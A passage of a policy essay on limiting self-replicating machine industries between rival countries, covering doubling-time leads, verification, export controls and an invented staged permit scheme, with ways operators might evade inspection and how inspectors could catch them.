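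If only one country allowed self-building machines, the danger would depend on which country it was. The table shows how long each country would take to match the combined output of the rest of the world if its own output doubled every year and no other country's grew.

| Starting share of world output | Years to match everyone else |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 |
| 5% | 4.2 |
| 15% | 2.5 |
| 25% | 1.6 |

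The actual times would be longer, because Binder expects the first doubling of electricity supply alone to take about four years. Other countries would have years to react to a small country but much less time to react to the United States or China, so an agreement between those two would be very useful even if no other country signed it.

Between two equal rivals, the danger is that one starts later. If both double in size every year, the one that starts t years earlier stays 2ᵗ times as large, so a two-year lead gives Binder's fourfold advantage. In Forethought's podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why having only twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance.

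Verification can shrink a cheater's lead. If inspectors found the new factories after three months and the rival needed another three to start building, the leader would be only 1.4 times as large as the rival. A country would then gain much less by cheating. But to start building within three months, a country would need designs, chips and machine tools ready in advance, and those preparations would look very much like cheating.

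Export controls can also delay a country that allows a machine society, for as long as it takes to replace what it can't import. When Japan cut off most of America's natural rubber in the Second World War, the United States built a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, which took four years even with enormous government spending, according to Denain and Rivière. Chips should take longer because they are much harder to make. Software is much easier to smuggle than a lithography machine, but controls on it can start faster. Binder reports that the US government temporarily restricted exports of the AI model Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

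Shared limits would need an enforcer. The organisers of the Global Call suggest a treaty, national regulators and an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. IDAIS proposes letting countries trade in world markets only if an international audit finds that their AI rules meet a common standard. The threat of losing trade works on countries and companies that need customers, but trade sanctions and fines would lose their force against a self-sufficient machine society, just when the danger was greatest. Enforcement therefore has to start while the industry still depends on imports.

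### An illustrative staged permit

A staged permit could tighten the rules as an industry came closer to self-sufficiency. The thresholds below are invented to show how such a permit might work.

| Stage | Closure | People still needed | Doubling time | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register | below 90% | over 10 million | over 5 years | Report all sites and suppliers every year |
| Inspect | 90–99% | 1–10 million | 2–5 years | Admit inspectors, who count chips and robots |
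| License | 99–99.9% | 100,000–1 million | 1–2 years | Get approval for every new factory |
| Stop | over 99.9%, or makes its own chips | under 100,000 | under 1 year | Stop expanding unless an international body agrees |

The permit would cover the whole network of sites that supply one another, whoever owns them. Closure would count only the share of parts, by mass, that the network makes without human labour, because otherwise any large national economy would score too high. The number of people needed would include everyone in the supply chain, so a small workshop that buys its chips would be counted as depending on millions of people. The doubling time would count only for networks that use more than a gigawatt of power. Without that threshold, today's humanoid makers might have to stop immediately, because they are growing very fast from almost nothing.

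A network would be subject to the strictest stage that any column puts it in. Suppose a network has 97% closure, needs 3 million people and doubles its machines every 18 months. The first two figures would put it in the inspection stage, but its doubling time would require a licence for each new factory. Inspectors would also have to visit more often as growth sped up. If they visited four times per doubling, the network would grow by about 19% between visits.

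An operator could evade the permit by splitting the network into five companies. If the whole network makes 99.5% of its own parts and each company makes a fifth of them, each has a closure of only about 20% and would only have to register. To catch this, inspectors would have to trace the parts, across borders if necessary, instead of relying on company names.

The operator could also pretend to need people. A network that needed only 50,000 workers could employ 2 million and give most of them jobs that machines could do. Inspectors couldn't rely on sending everyone home for a month and measuring how much output fell, because the operator could tell the machines to stop. Inspectors would have to look for abilities the operator was hiding, such as robots trained for jobs that only people supposedly did, or repairs made while nobody was on site.

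Growth is also easy to disguise. The operator could build a large stock of machine tools, leave them idle, report slow growth, and then double its robots within months. The permit should therefore limit the capacity to build machines as well as the number built.

Some machines might never appear in the records. If inspectors could count robots only to within 2%, an operator with 10 million could hide 200,000. If the hidden robots doubled in number every year and had a secret supply of chips, they would outnumber the declared ones in under six years. Comparing chip deliveries with chips in use would be the best check, but it would fail once the robots had a hidden chip plant.

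A government would be the hardest operator to regulate, because it would be issuing permits to itself. Inspectors from a rival country would have a much stronger reason to look closely than its own inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into missile sites for this reason, and a permit system for machine industry would probably need the same arrangement between the United States and China.
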